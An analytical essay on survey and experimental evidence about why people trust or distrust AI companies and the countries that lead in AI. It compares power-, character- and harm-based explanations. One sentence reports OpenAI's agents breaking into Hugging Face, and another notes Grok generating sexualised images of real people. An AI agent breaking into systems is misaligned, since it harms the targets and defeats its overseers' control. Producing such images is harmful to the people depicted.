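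People may be reacting to the power they think each country has, which can differ from its share of chips. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and clear majorities in 11 of them, including Britain, Canada and France, thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. If people in Pew's survey believed the same, China's last place would fit the structural explanation. But perceived strength did not make everyone distrust China. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust in Public First's poll, and in Pew's survey more people trusted than distrusted China to regulate AI in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia.

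Trust in a country to regulate AI also depends heavily on people's general opinion of that country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15% on the left. Both groups of Australians depend on the same American companies, so their answers probably reflect their opinion of the American government more than their opinion of its lead in AI. The AI poll therefore adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

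Public First asked whose AI models people trusted. They put their own country's first, followed by Japan's, with American models just behind. All three explanations can account for high trust in Japan and the EU:

- On the structural explanation, people trust them because neither controls much of the AI that others depend on. People may also prefer their own country's models because its courts and voters can restrain the companies that make them.
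- On the character explanation, Japan and the EU are democracies with good reputations abroad, and the EU is well known for its data protection laws.
- On the harm explanation, people do not associate either of them with AI that threatens their jobs, and European rules promise to prevent some harms.

Each explanation fits some of the details poorly. If power were the main cause of distrust, American models should have ranked well below Japanese ones. The EU has more power over its members than over other countries, yet slightly more people trust it in the typical member state (54%) than in the typical non-member (48%). Members' votes in the EU do give them some check on its power. Trust also varies widely among members, from about 70% in Germany and the Netherlands to about 40% in Greece and Italy. Greeks experienced the EU's power directly when it imposed harsh conditions on loans to their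 government after 2010, though they may resent the hardship more than the power.

Japan's history offers some support for the structural explanation. In the 1980s, when Japanese companies seemed likely to overtake American ones, many Americans saw Japan as a threat even though it was a democratic ally. Their fear faded after Japan's economy stagnated. But Americans had also lost jobs to Japanese competition, so harm could also explain why the fear grew and then faded. If Japan became a leader in AI, today's trust in it might not last.

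Europeans distrust technology companies from both leading countries. *EU survey finds deep distrust of US and Chinese tech firms* (Gülen, 2026) reports on a Politico survey of 6,698 people in six EU countries. About 84% did not trust American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93% did not trust Chinese ones. They trusted European companies more. American companies hold far more European data than Chinese ones, so the small difference in distrust goes against the structural explanation. The high distrust of both fits that explanation better, because Europeans have less control over foreign companies than over their own. But the question was about privacy, and people might answer differently about access to AI models.

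Distrust often has little effect on what people use. Only 19% of non-Americans in Public First's poll said they did not trust an American model, and most of that group still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People may also trust a government to regulate AI without accepting its dominance. A Nigerian who trusts the US government to write sensible rules may still want Nigerian data to stay in Nigeria, and more than three-quarters of the people Public First polled thought it important to keep data in their own country.

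Public opinion of a country is a poor predictor of government policy towards it. Japan and South Korea have both signed Pax Silica, although only half of Japanese people and 45% of South Koreans had a favourable opinion of the United States in 2026. Their governments also have to consider their need for American military protection and Nvidia chips, which would remain under a new American president.

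## Surveys of opinion about AI companies

A country has only one government at a time, but several AI companies of similar strength compete for the same customers. If people resent these companies for their power, they should feel much the same about all the large ones. Wide differences in opinion would suggest that people are judging each company by its behavior.

### How American opinion has changed

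The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all the results since the question was first asked in 2021. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| Share of Americans | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
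|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all the rise came in the first half of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew worded the question differently in 2021 but used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so the wording can't explain the jump. Opposition also grew in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023. It asked about the use of AI in seven kinds of decision, and the share of people who found it completely unacceptable rose from 23% to 30%.

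This timing does not fit the structural explanation well, because OpenAI's compute grew many times over after 2023 while concern hardly changed. However, few people follow how many chips a company has, and Pew asks about AI in daily life, which people may dislike without thinking about who owns it.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup found that the share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it fell to 27% in a May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The leading companies became more powerful throughout those years, so their growing power can't explain why opinion improved before it worsened.

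Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that in November only 33% of Americans had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group in the survey.

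Public opinion has changed fastest on data centres. Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* cites a Gallup poll of 1,000 adults, published in May 2026, in which 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% strongly. The polling firm Change Research found that opposition to local construction rose from 26% of voters in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026.

In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats between October 2025 and February 2026, but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. Because both groups live in the same state and deal with the same companies, the difference probably has more to do with President Trump, who supports rapid construction, than with the companies' power or the cost of electricity.

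### How people rate different companies

Many Americans don't know the main AI companies well enough to compare them. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 and found that 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Very few were bluffing, since only 1.8% said they had heard of a company the researchers had made up.

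The polling firm Morning Consult asks Americans how much they trust each brand "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. The last column of the table excludes people who had no opinion. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Brand | Compute used | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Distrust among those with an opinion |
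|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 1.6 million | 38% | 15% | 47% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 17% | 9% | 73% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 32% | 23% | 44% | 42% |
| Meta AI | 1.0 million | 38% | 30% | 32% | 44% |
| xAI | 0.6 million | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 55% |

Distrust varies widely among the five companies and does not rise with their power. xAI used the least compute and attracted the most distrust. Google's AI model, Gemini, attracted the least distrust, although Google used more than twice as much compute as xAI. The explanation based on the companies' character fits these results better, but many people were probably judging something other than AI. Google's score may depend heavily on opinions of its search engine, Meta's on opinions of Facebook, and xAI's on opinions of Musk.

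The companies also share a level of distrust. Of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, AI is the tenth most distrusted among people who know the brands, with slightly more distrust than social media. Adobe Firefly was the only AI brand in the less distrusted half of all the brands Morning Consult tracks.

Americans judge AI companies much more harshly as a group than individually. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that in July 2026, 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts had an unfavourable view of "AI companies" and 23% had a favourable one. Yet no more than 30% of Americans distrusted any one brand in the table. Lipset and Schneider found the same difference between opinions of big business and opinions of the individual firms within it. The difference may also exist in Britain. *New YouGov polls find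 Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, but Laughlin found that more Britons trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it.

AI companies rank differently depending on what pollsters ask. The Harris Poll's 2026 ranking of company reputations put Anthropic 15th out of 100 and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans* asked about products instead, and people who knew the products had a better impression of ChatGPT (a score of 22) than of Anthropic's Claude (15). Users were more satisfied with Claude than with Gemini or ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. People seem to distinguish between companies once they know them, but these polls don't show a consistent preference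 for one.

### Distrust of chief executives

Young adults gave the heads of AI companies much more uniform ratings. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 and asked which of nine executives and investors they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". In the results, which CNBC published in August 2026, more than two-thirds distrusted each of the heads of the five leading developers. The figures were about 76% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 74% for Google's Sundar Pichai, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, gives 71% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman.

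These results are hard to reconcile with the brand ratings. Anthropic was one of the more trusted brands, but more young people distrusted Amodei than distrusted Musk, probably because many of them had never heard of Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, got 35% trust and 65% distrust, which add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". YouGov found that only 46% of Americans had heard of even Altman.

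In the CNBC poll, 79% of respondents distrusted the investor Peter Thiel. But when Navigator Research asked adults of all ages for their opinion of him in June 2026, only 23% had an unfavourable opinion and 8% a favourable one, so most had no opinion of him.

The CNBC poll therefore partly measures what young people assume about someone who runs an AI company, since respondents who had never heard of Amodei can't have been judging his conduct. The stereotype content model would predict this, because people infer a powerful stranger's character from his position. The structural explanation fits too, but the behaviour of better-known companies may also have taught young people to expect the worst. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei similarly attributed the public's view of AI to "a crisis of trust" that began decades earlier and extends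 to governments as well as companies.

### Events that affected one company

If a company's conduct affects public opinion of it, that opinion should change after the company does something unusual, while opinion of its rivals stays the same. Early in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal might explain Anthropic's high place in the Harris ranking, but Harris had never included the company before, so there is no earlier score for comparison (The Washington Times, 2026).

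Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. The dispute therefore made little difference to the general public's trust in either company, probably because most people had no opinion of Anthropic.

The effect is clearer when opinion is split by party. In 2024 Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Nvidia and Meta also became more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, while the gap for Anthropic was 1 point. Democrats may have rated companies lower for being close to Trump, but not Anthropic, which had defied him. However, Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, so the Republicans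 who rated it may not be typical of their party.

xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points over the same year, the largest fall of any leading AI brand. Regulators in several countries had investigated its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised images of real people. That looks like a reaction to conduct until one compares it with Perplexity, a smaller company that had no scandal on that scale and fell by 5.4 points. Gemini gained 6 points, so the industry was not simply sinking together.

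Morning Consult's figures end in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Comparing OpenAI's rating before and after the break-in, with Google's as a control, would be one of the better tests of the character explanation.

### The reasons people give

In May 2026, Laughlin's survey of 1,048 adults offered 16 criticisms of American AI companies and asked people which ones they agreed with. The criticisms fall roughly into the three explanations:

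| Type of criticism | Number | Examples | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 8 | Spreading misinformation (39%), threatening jobs (38%), wasting electricity and water (29%) | 30% |
| Conduct | 6 | Dismissing legitimate concerns (33%), misusing personal data (33%), untrustworthy leaders (28%) | 31% |
| Power | 2 | Having too much influence (30%), forcing products on people (23%) | 27% |

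No type of criticism stands out, although the two most common types are both about harm. Some criticisms fit more than one type, such as misusing personal data, which is both harmful and dishonest.

Most people agree that technology companies are too powerful when pollsters ask them directly, but far fewer raise the complaint themselves. In a poll commissioned by an association of smaller technology companies, seven in ten Americans agreed that large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). When Navigator Research asked people in April 2026 to pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics, 34% picked technology and AI companies, fewer than the 40% who picked oil and gas. In the August survey on data centres, relatively few people mentioned distrust of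 the industry when answering in their own words.

Other questions combine all three explanations. In July 2026, 65% of people Navigator Research surveyed in closely contested districts agreed that AI chief executives were "part of a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful products and use the money to manipulate politics. Someone could agree because of the corruption, the harm or the political influence.

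Opposition to data centres is easier to interpret because nearly all the reasons opponents give concern the centres' drawbacks. In the Gallup poll, about half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic worries.

### How much harm can explain

In the CNBC poll, 45% of young adults expected AI to damage their careers and 69% distrusted Altman. Even if everyone who expected damage distrusted him, at least 24% would still have distrusted him without expecting it, so expected career damage can account for at most about two-thirds of the distrust. Jobs already lost can account for less. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports a separate Axios and Generation Lab survey of 1,075 young adults, in which 27% said that they or someone close to them had lost a job because an employer switched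 to AI.

People may also worry about harm to others, though, and this fear is common enough to cover almost all the distrust. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The same report shows how this expectation and general concern about AI changed in each age group:

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
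|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Concern rose most among young people, who also became much more pessimistic about jobs, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, whose expectations about jobs changed least. The companies had the same power over the whole country, so a change in that power can't explain why concern rose in one age group and fell in another. However, the comparison covers only four age groups, and what young people read online may have made them more pessimistic about both questions.

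Differences by income suggest the same thing. Laughlin found that people earning over $100,000 were more likely to trust than distrust AI companies to use AI responsibly, by 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 were more likely to distrust them, by 22 points. Poorer people have more to fear from losing a job. But they are also less able to refuse when an employer or landlord makes them deal with an AI system, and if the structural explanation is right, they would resent that.

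By a rough estimate, harm explains about four-fifths of the opposition to data centres and about half of the hostility to the companies. The first figure comes from the reasons people gave in the August survey, excluding those that fit no explanation. The second is closer to a guess, because it reflects harm's share of the criticisms people agreed with in Laughlin's survey, and would have been different if the survey had listed other criticisms.

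### Whether the critics are a vocal minority

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 to check whether the loudest opponents of AI give a false impression of what most people think. All five surveys found more negative than positive opinion, despite asking different questions. The comparison includes only pollsters who choose people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for often give misleading results. Concern also crosses party lines, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

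Strong hostility is less common. In the Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society, far more than the 2% who called it "extremely good". More than half of the people in the Gallup survey thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of respondents had a favourable view of AI in early October 2026 and 45% had an unfavourable one, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The change may be the start of a recovery or a chance difference between the two samples. In the same month, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

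A better reason to doubt the strength of the backlash is that AI decided few votes in November 2026. Most people who dislike the companies have more pressing worries. Culpepper and Lee would call their dislike latent opinion, and a proposed data centre can make them act on it. CNBC obtained a memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centres had become a "sleeper issue" in the elections.

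Rising use of AI does not necessarily mean that people approve of it. The share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and only 16% expected it to be good. Alberto also cites a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, in which excitement about AI fell by 18 points in a year even among those who used it every day. Some people may use AI because they are afraid of falling behind classmates and colleagues who use it.

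### Milder opinion abroad

Opinion is much more favorable in many other countries. Laughlin compared net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and found it was 73 points in India, 60 in Vietnam and 47 in South Korea, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Scores varied within Asia, and Japan's was only 21.

This compares opinions of one company, with the same products and leaders, among people who have very different amounts of control over it. Americans can sue OpenAI and elect the politicians who regulate it, while Indians and Vietnamese can do little if it cuts them off. The structural explanation predicts more resentment in India and Vietnam, but Laughlin found far less. People there may expect AI to bring them more opportunities than losses. Surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average, which probably makes these scores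 too high.

People outside the United States do not seem to blame OpenAI for what the American government does. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by about 5 points in both France and Germany, while opinion of the United States fell in both countries. Canada and Australia may be exceptions, since trust in ChatGPT fell by 3 points in Canada and 7 in Australia. But trust also fell slightly in the United States, so the decline may have more to do with what people read about AI in English than with Trump.

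## Experiments that vary power and character separately

To test how power affects attitudes, researchers can describe an invented company or country as strong to some people and weak to others, keeping the rest of the description the same. Surveys of Canadians' views of OpenAI can't isolate the effect of its size in this way, because there is no otherwise identical company a tenth as large to compare it with.

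### Why random assignment helps

Suppose 400 people read about a foreign country. A coin toss decides whether each person reads that the country is much stronger than their own or equal to it, and a second toss decides whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. This makes four versions, with about 100 readers each. Because chance decides who reads what, the four groups should have similar ages, politics and prior opinions. If one group is more hostile to the country than another, the difference in descriptions is the likely cause.

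The researchers can compare a strong democracy with an equally strong dictatorship, and a strong dictatorship with a weak one, which isn't possible when comparing the United States with China.

However, random assignment only controls what people read, so someone who reads that a country is very strong may still infer that it is aggressive.

### Military power and shared identity

In *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007) varied military power and shared identity in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants felt more threatened when their own side was militarily weaker. Sharing an identity with the other side made them feel less threatened and more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

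These results support both the structural and the character explanations, but shared identity is an imperfect measure of character because it describes how two groups are related. A country can behave the same way towards two neighbours and still seem familiar to one and foreign to the other.

Power and identity also interacted in two of the three studies, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose people rate the threat from another country on a scale from 1 to 7:

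| | Equally strong country | Much stronger country | Effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different identity | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Shared identity | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Greater power adds 2 points to the threat when identities differ but only half a point when people share an identity. The average effect of 1.25 points describes neither case well.

It is also impossible to say how much of the threat comes from power, because the answer depends on whether power or identity changes first. The threat rating is 3 points higher for a much stronger country with a different identity than for an equally strong one with a shared identity. If power changes first, it adds 0.5 points, a sixth of the increase, and identity adds the other 2.5. If identity changes first, it adds 1 point and power adds the other 2, which is two-thirds of the increase.

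An interaction like this would change how to interpret swings in foreign opinion of the United States. If Germans stopped seeing Americans as people like themselves, they might begin to mind an American lead that had not bothered them before. Their opinion of the United States would fall sharply while American power stayed the same, but it would have fallen less if the United States had been weaker.

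Weaker groups may also hide their resentment. *Power and threat in intergroup conflict* (Kamans, Otten and Gordijn) found that powerless groups felt more threatened, angrier and more afraid than powerful ones. When the other group was physically threatening, the powerless groups' fear led them to avoid it.

But feeling powerful can also make people feel threatened. In other experiments, feeling powerful made people think more intuitively, which led them to exaggerate threats. Similarly, in a 2020 survey, members of the Russian elite who thought Russia was becoming more powerful were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats. A leading country may therefore also fear weaker ones.

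### Images of other countries

In *Images in International Relations*, Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) tested whether the images in image theory, such as the ally or the imperialist, work as schemata, mental templates that lead people to fill in missing information. If they do, telling participants about a country's power may also change what they believe about its motives.

Other researchers have varied a country's past conduct. In *Images and policy preferences* (1997), participants read material suggesting either a hostile or a friendlier history with their opponent, then took part in a simulated international conflict. Those with the hostile history had more negative attitudes and chose more aggressive policies. The experiment varied cultural differences separately, so this effect did not depend on the opponent also being culturally different.

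### Whether a rising power is a democracy

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks kept a country's power the same and changed its type of government. They asked 762 British and 1,273 American adults to imagine an unnamed country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Tomz and Weeks then asked respondents whether their own country's armed forces should attack the unnamed country's nuclear sites.

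Among the British, 34% supported attacking the non-democracy and 21% supported attacking the democracy, compared with 53% and 42% among Americans. Both versions of the country were equally close to having a bomb, so the difference must come from the type of government or from something people associated with that type of government.

The experiment can't show how much hostility the bomb caused, because every version of the country was building one. But two in five Americans would have supported attacking even a democracy. They may have feared its new power, or thought that any additional nuclear state made an accident more likely.

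*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in China that found the same reluctance to attack democracies that people in democracies show. This is evidence that people in democracies are not just favouring countries like their own. The Chinese result may be fragile, because in another experiment Chinese respondents did not seem to distinguish between democracies and other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. UN approval also had a larger effect than democracy in both China and Brazil, which is consistent with Tyler's finding that people care about fair procedures.

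Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy raised a different objection in 2025. They argued that Americans who read the word "democracy" imagine a mostly white population, which makes them reluctant to attack. If so, the experiments had measured the effect of race.

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, replied that for this argument to hold, the word "democracy" has to change what people believe about the race of the country's population, and that belief has to change their support for an attack. The effect through race is the product of these two effects. If the word made an extra 20% of readers imagine a white population, and imagining one lowered support for an attack by 15 points, race would account for 20% of 15, or 3 points, of the 11-point difference among Americans.

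Tomz and Weeks found little evidence for either step. They reexamined an earlier survey in which people had described the imaginary country in their own words. Nobody mentioned skin colour, and on average fewer than one person in 20 used any word that could refer to race or ethnicity. When asked directly to guess the population's race, people guessed "white" more often for a democracy, but the question may have suggested the idea to them. In Rathbun and colleagues' own experiments, people were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one.

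The same problem would arise in an experiment about AI companies. If participants read that a company controls 90% of its market, some may assume it cheated its competitors. Their hostility could then come from the company's power or from the conduct they assumed. Describing the company's conduct in every version would reduce this problem, although some participants might not believe the description.

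### Trump or his policy

Because American policy and the presidency can change independently, *Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?* (Agadjanian and Horiuchi, 2020) varied the speaker and the policy separately in an online survey of more than 3,000 Japanese people in April and May 2017. Each person read a statement of about 40 words, attributed to either Donald Trump or "a U.S. congressman". The statement was either cooperative or uncooperative towards Japan, and concerned either security or educational and cultural exchanges. In one uncooperative version, Trump said that Japan should pay for all of its own protection.

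The content of the policy had about four times as much effect on opinion of the United States as Trump's name did. An uncooperative statement from a congressman lowered opinion by 0.22 points compared with a cooperative one. Trump's name lowered opinion considerably further when the statement was uncooperative, but had no significant effect when it was cooperative. The topic of the statement made little difference.

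This is good evidence that people respond to what a country proposes to do, and that they did not reject every message from a president they disliked. Japanese opinion of the United States also recovered 10 points the following year. Horiuchi and Agadjanian (2018), in *Since Trump's election, the U.S. image abroad has plummeted*, attribute this recovery to Trump's friendlier behaviour towards Japan.

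The experiment provides less evidence about power, because a president can do far more to Japan than one member of Congress can. Agadjanian and Horiuchi think most Japanese people don't know enough about the American system for this to matter, but people can know that the president is more powerful without understanding the system. Participants may have reacted badly to Trump's uncooperative statements because they disliked him, or because he could act on them. Comparing Trump with another president would have kept the power of the office the same.

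The sample was also younger, better educated and more female than the Japanese population. Agadjanian and Horiuchi chose Japan partly because its people liked the United States, so their opinion had plenty of room to fall. People in a country that distrusted the United States might have responded less favorably to a cooperative message.

### Sympathy for the weaker side

If people resent power, they should side with whichever party looks weaker, even when nothing else has changed. *The Appeal of the Underdog* (Vandello, Goldschmied and Richards, 2007) tested this in four studies. In one about the Olympics, Americans preferred countries with poor medal records to the favourites.

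Another study used the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. All participants read the same essay about the region's history, with one of two maps. One showed the Palestinian territories next to a larger Israel, while the other showed a small Israel among larger Arab neighbours. Participants tended to see whichever side looked smaller as the underdog, support it more and think its position more justified.

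This experiment comes closer than most to changing an actor's apparent power without changing its character. The essay described the same people and events in both cases. However, the second map also changed who Israel's opponent seemed to be, from the Palestinians to the surrounding Arab countries, which may have changed some participants' views.

In *Moral Judgments of the Powerless and Powerful in Violent Intergroup Conflicts*, Vandello, Michniewicz and Goldschmied described violence by an invented country. People thought the same acts were more moral and easier to justify when the country was smaller and less powerful. If people judge companies the same way, a large AI developer would attract more criticism than a small one for the same behaviour.

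The weaker side can lose this advantage by using violence. In a second study, people judged Israel's construction of settlements less harshly when they read that Palestinians had resisted it violently than when they read that the resistance was peaceful. Opponents of a dominant company might similarly increase sympathy for it by attacking its buildings or employees.

Vandello and colleagues' earlier studies also suggest that people care about more than who is likely to win. Participants thought underdogs tried harder, which partly explained why they liked them. In a study of an imaginary sports event, people supported the team with the lower chance of winning unless it also had more resources than its opponent. By this logic, Meta would get little sympathy for having weaker AI models than OpenAI, because Meta has more money.

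Sympathy for the weak is also different from resentment of the strong, since someone may support the smaller country in an Olympic final without disliking the larger one. Neither country has any control over the spectator, whereas an AI supplier may have a lot of control over its customers.

### Who people want to control AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of options and varies their features at random to measure how each feature affects people's choices. The options were proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen public safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

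Overall, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. They preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each. These figures slightly understate the preferences because, for any given feature, the two proposals matched in about 43% of pairs, so people could not choose between them on it. When two proposals differed on safety, people chose the safer one about 61% of the time. When they differed on who would write the rules, people chose governments about 53% of the time.

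The results varied by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
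| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The last column fits the structural explanation well. People in all five countries that depend on foreign AI preferred international rules, which might give their governments some control over that AI. People in the two leading countries did not, perhaps because such rules would constrain their own governments and companies. But Lundgren and Tallberg could not assign people to countries at random, so other differences between the countries may explain the pattern. Resentment of corporate power also does not easily explain Brazilians' slight preference for firms, since most of the leading firms are foreign.

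The harm explanation has stronger support. Safety mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules, and it mattered even more to people who considered AI risky. These people were also more likely to want AI regulated at all. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation, which is surprising if distrust of the companies drives the demand for rules.

But the experiment measured opinions on who should write the rules, not on who should own the models, and it named no company or government. People might accept a technology firm as a source of technical standards but object strongly if they learned that the firm was OpenAI or Huawei.

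People had no clear preference between governments and firms in the workplace, but they preferred governments in policing and war. Police forces and armies can do people more serious harm than most employers can, and can be harder to escape, so either harm or power could explain the difference.

### The same chatbot from different countries

Two other groups of experiments gave an AI system different nationalities. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate with a chatbot in April 2026. Half read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the other half read that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company. All of them were actually talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They debated either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid,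 and the chatbot argued against the participant's view.

Before the conversation, participants who believed the chatbot was Chinese trusted its goodwill and honesty 0.26 standard deviations less than those who believed it was American. About 60% of those who believed it was American trusted it more than the average participant who believed it was Chinese. The two groups were equally confident in its competence. Both companies were new and equally unknown, so the gap in trust probably came from what participants thought of China.

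The gap in trust did not make the chatbot less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved about 10 points closer to its position on average, and its supposed nationality made no significant difference. The data were about 12 times as likely if nationality had no effect on persuasion as if it had one. Participants in the Chinese group did not argue back more. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not remember the chatbot's name or nationality, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

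Collective narcissism, an inflated and easily offended pride in one's own nation, made people harder for both chatbots to persuade, and by the same amount. Liu and colleagues had expected a larger effect for the Chinese chatbot.

These results suggest that distrust of a country can have little effect on how people respond to its AI. But the chatbot had no control over anything the participants needed, so they had no reason to fear it. The debates were also not about China, and an argument in favour of Chinese policy might have made the participants more suspicious.

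In Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, origin mattered more to how people evaluated an AI system than it did to persuasion in Liu and colleagues' work. Cheng analysed social media discussions of a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Stories about the mistreatment of the hardware company spread into discussions of the foreign AI, while people talked about the domestic AI with national pride. In a survey experiment, messages that presented foreign technology as a threat to the nation reduced positive feelings towards the foreign AI.

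People therefore seem to blame an AI system for what its home government has done to another company. This fits the character explanation, although the conduct they object to is the government's. It also suggests that American chip restrictions could hurt the reputation of American AI companies that had no part in them.

Cheng's third study presented the same model as the work of the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The last label is useful because open-source software has no single owner who can withdraw it. If people preferred the open-source model to the rival's, they might be responding to the absence of such an owner, or they might simply dislike the rival. A fourth label, an open-source model from the rival country, would help to separate these explanations.

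### Dominant companies and real stakes

None of these experiments varied a company's market power and its conduct independently. A researcher could do so by describing a fictional AI company and varying whether it serves 10% or 90% of a country's hospitals and whether it kept or broke a promise not to sell patients' data. To keep the harm equal, the two descriptions with a broken promise would need to include the same number of affected patients.

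The structural explanation predicts more hostility to the company with 90% of the market, even if it has kept its promise. The character explanation predicts that only the broken promise will affect hostility. If power makes people more sensitive to bad conduct, the broken promise should raise hostility more at 90% than at 10%.

Such an experiment would still be brief. People form opinions of real companies over years of using their products and reading about them, while Agadjanian and Horiuchi's participants read a statement of about 40 words. A statement that short could have too little effect because people quickly forget it, or too much because they read it without other news competing for their attention. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts that long.

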